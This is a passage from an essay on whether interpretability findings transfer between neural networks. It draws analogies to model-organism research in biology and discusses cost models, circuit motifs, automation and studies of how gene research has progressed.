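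The search for genes that cause rare diseases is a more recent example. UBC's *Leveraging the power of model organisms to diagnose and develop new therapies* says that before 2010 it was very difficult to find the mutation responsible for a rare disease. Geneticists can now sequence a patient's whole genome for less than $1,000. Transfer can't explain this change, because flies and mice are as closely related to us now as they were before 2010.

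Even with cheap sequencing, researchers still need model organisms to find out which of the many variants that might be causing a patient's disease actually do. Sequencing gives them more candidates to test in flies and mice, and the tests make the sequences more useful. The discovery of *CDK1* also depended on both transfer and new methods for putting DNA into yeast, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the result was due to each.

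### Methods that carry over when findings don't

A method can work on every network even if no two networks contain the same circuit. Olah and colleagues note that none of their seven tests for curve detectors is specific to curves. With some changes, they also work for high-low frequency detectors, and probably for many other features. In the cost model, a better method reduces the work of studying a system from scratch, whatever the value of *p*. Halving that work would double the speed of a field in which no findings transferred. By comparison, reusing findings that hold 30% of the time would speed up a field by only a quarter, at *c* = 0.1.

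Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit motifs" for patterns that recur in different circuits. These motifs fall between a method and a specific finding. One motif, which they call "unioning over cases", appears in the part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A researcher who knows the motif can look for it in circuits unrelated to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, but they also think researchers need to understand a good number of circuits first.

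If they are right, interpretability could progress quickly even if strong universality is false. Researchers would have to work out the details of each new model, but they would know what kinds of patterns to expect. Modular addition may be an example, since the general method carries over but the frequencies don't.

### Automation

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the degree of universality should influence how researchers use their time. If the same mechanisms recur in most models, analysing one model in detail by hand is worthwhile, because software could later look for the known circuits in new models. If the low-level details differ in every model, this manual work is less worthwhile, and researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work at scale and use them to monitor the higher-level representations they care about most.

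The cost model gives a rough threshold for this argument. Suppose automation reduces the cost of studying a system from scratch from 1 to *d*, while a check still costs *c*. Checking an old finding first costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and starting from scratch costs *d*. Checking first is therefore worthwhile only if

*c* < *pd*

With *c* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, reusing findings remains worthwhile until automation has cut the effort of discovery to a ninth of its original level. With *p* = 0.3, it stops being worthwhile once that effort falls below about a third. Weak universality therefore strengthens the case for automation, as Gurnee and colleagues say. However, automation may also reduce the effort of checking. If both efforts fall in the same proportion, reusing findings is as worthwhile as before.

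It is less clear how much easier discovery has become. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". Sparse autoencoders have since automated part of this work, but researchers still have to work out what the features represent and how the model uses them.

Automated results also need checking, since explanations of features in an untrained GPT-2 received high scores. If discovery takes almost no effort but its results remain unreliable, researchers will spend most of their time deciding which results to believe.

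Gurnee and colleagues suggest that features and circuits found in many models are probably more fundamental, so researchers should study them first. Researchers would then save time by using universality to choose which of thousands of automated results to examine, even if nobody reused an explanation from one model in another.

### Evidence on cause and effect

Measuring how much transfer has sped up a field requires knowing how fast the field would have moved without it. The most relevant evidence comes from research on human genes.

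Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict the year researchers first reported each human gene. When they used 430 properties of the genes, such as their length and how actively cells use them, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual years was 0.48. It rose to 0.71 when they added the years researchers had first reported related genes in model organisms. Papers that reported new human genes also cited work on non-human genes unusually often, and researchers have studied genes found only in humans less.

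Stoeger and colleagues conclude that work on model organisms drives research on human genes. This is plausible and supported by the citations, but the correlation could have other explanations. A new technique may reveal a gene in mice and humans at about the same time, or researchers may study a mouse gene because its human counterpart is already known to matter in a disease. The 430 properties can account for only some of these influences.

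Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, come closer to a causal estimate, though of a different effect. Their working paper covers research on 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019, which they grouped by the strength of the evidence for the genes that researchers had linked to each disease before 2000. Diseases with a moderately promising early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later major breakthrough than diseases whose early genes had all looked poor. A moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average, compared with a typical wait of about 20 years.

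Early results were not random, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used the genes that humans share with mice to test whether those results caused the delay. A human gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too, and scientists tend to explore such genes first. The shared genes happen to be important for some diseases but not for others. The researchers treated this difference as a nearly random influence on how promising the early results looked, and the analysis supported their main finding.

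Their explanation is that a fairly good result can discourage people from looking for a better one. In a small example of their model, five researchers each choose one of five genes to study, see everyone's results, and then choose again. Each gene has a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10.

1. If nobody knows anything at the start, the researchers try different genes. Each expects 3.5 in the first round. In the second they all choose the best gene found, which is worth 8.2 on average, for a total of 11.7. There is a 67% chance that they find a gene worth 10.
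2. If everyone knows from the start that one gene is worth 5, each researcher can choose it twice and get 10. Someone who alone tries a new gene first expects only 9.5. All five therefore choose the known gene, and nobody finds one worth 10.

People behaved similarly in an online experiment. Groups that knew about a medium-value option at the start were 56% less likely to find the best option than groups that started with no information, although their total payoffs were only 5% lower.

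So cheap experiments on mice can sometimes slow research down by drawing attention to genes that are easy to study but not very important. The 2.8-year delay comes from a particular kind of early result, not from using mice, because biologists could use mice to study both groups of diseases.

Biologists' choice of genes also limits their progress, and transfer does not fix this. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that large experiments often turn up little-known genes, but researchers shift their focus back to well-known ones when they write up their results. Stoeger and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, at the existing rate, it would take at least another five decades to study every human gene sufficiently. Interpretability researchers may develop the same habit, since most of their work has covered only a few model families.

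Neither study of human genes measures how much transfer has changed the pace of biology. The studies of neural networks test whether findings carry over, but not whether this has made research faster. Interpretability researchers could test this fairly easily by giving some teams a circuit from an older model, giving other teams only the general methods, and asking all of them to explain the same behaviour in a new model. They could then compare how long the teams took and how well each explanation predicted the effects of interventions. The test would have to include several behaviours, because a known circuit for induction would probably save much more time than one for identifying indirect objects.
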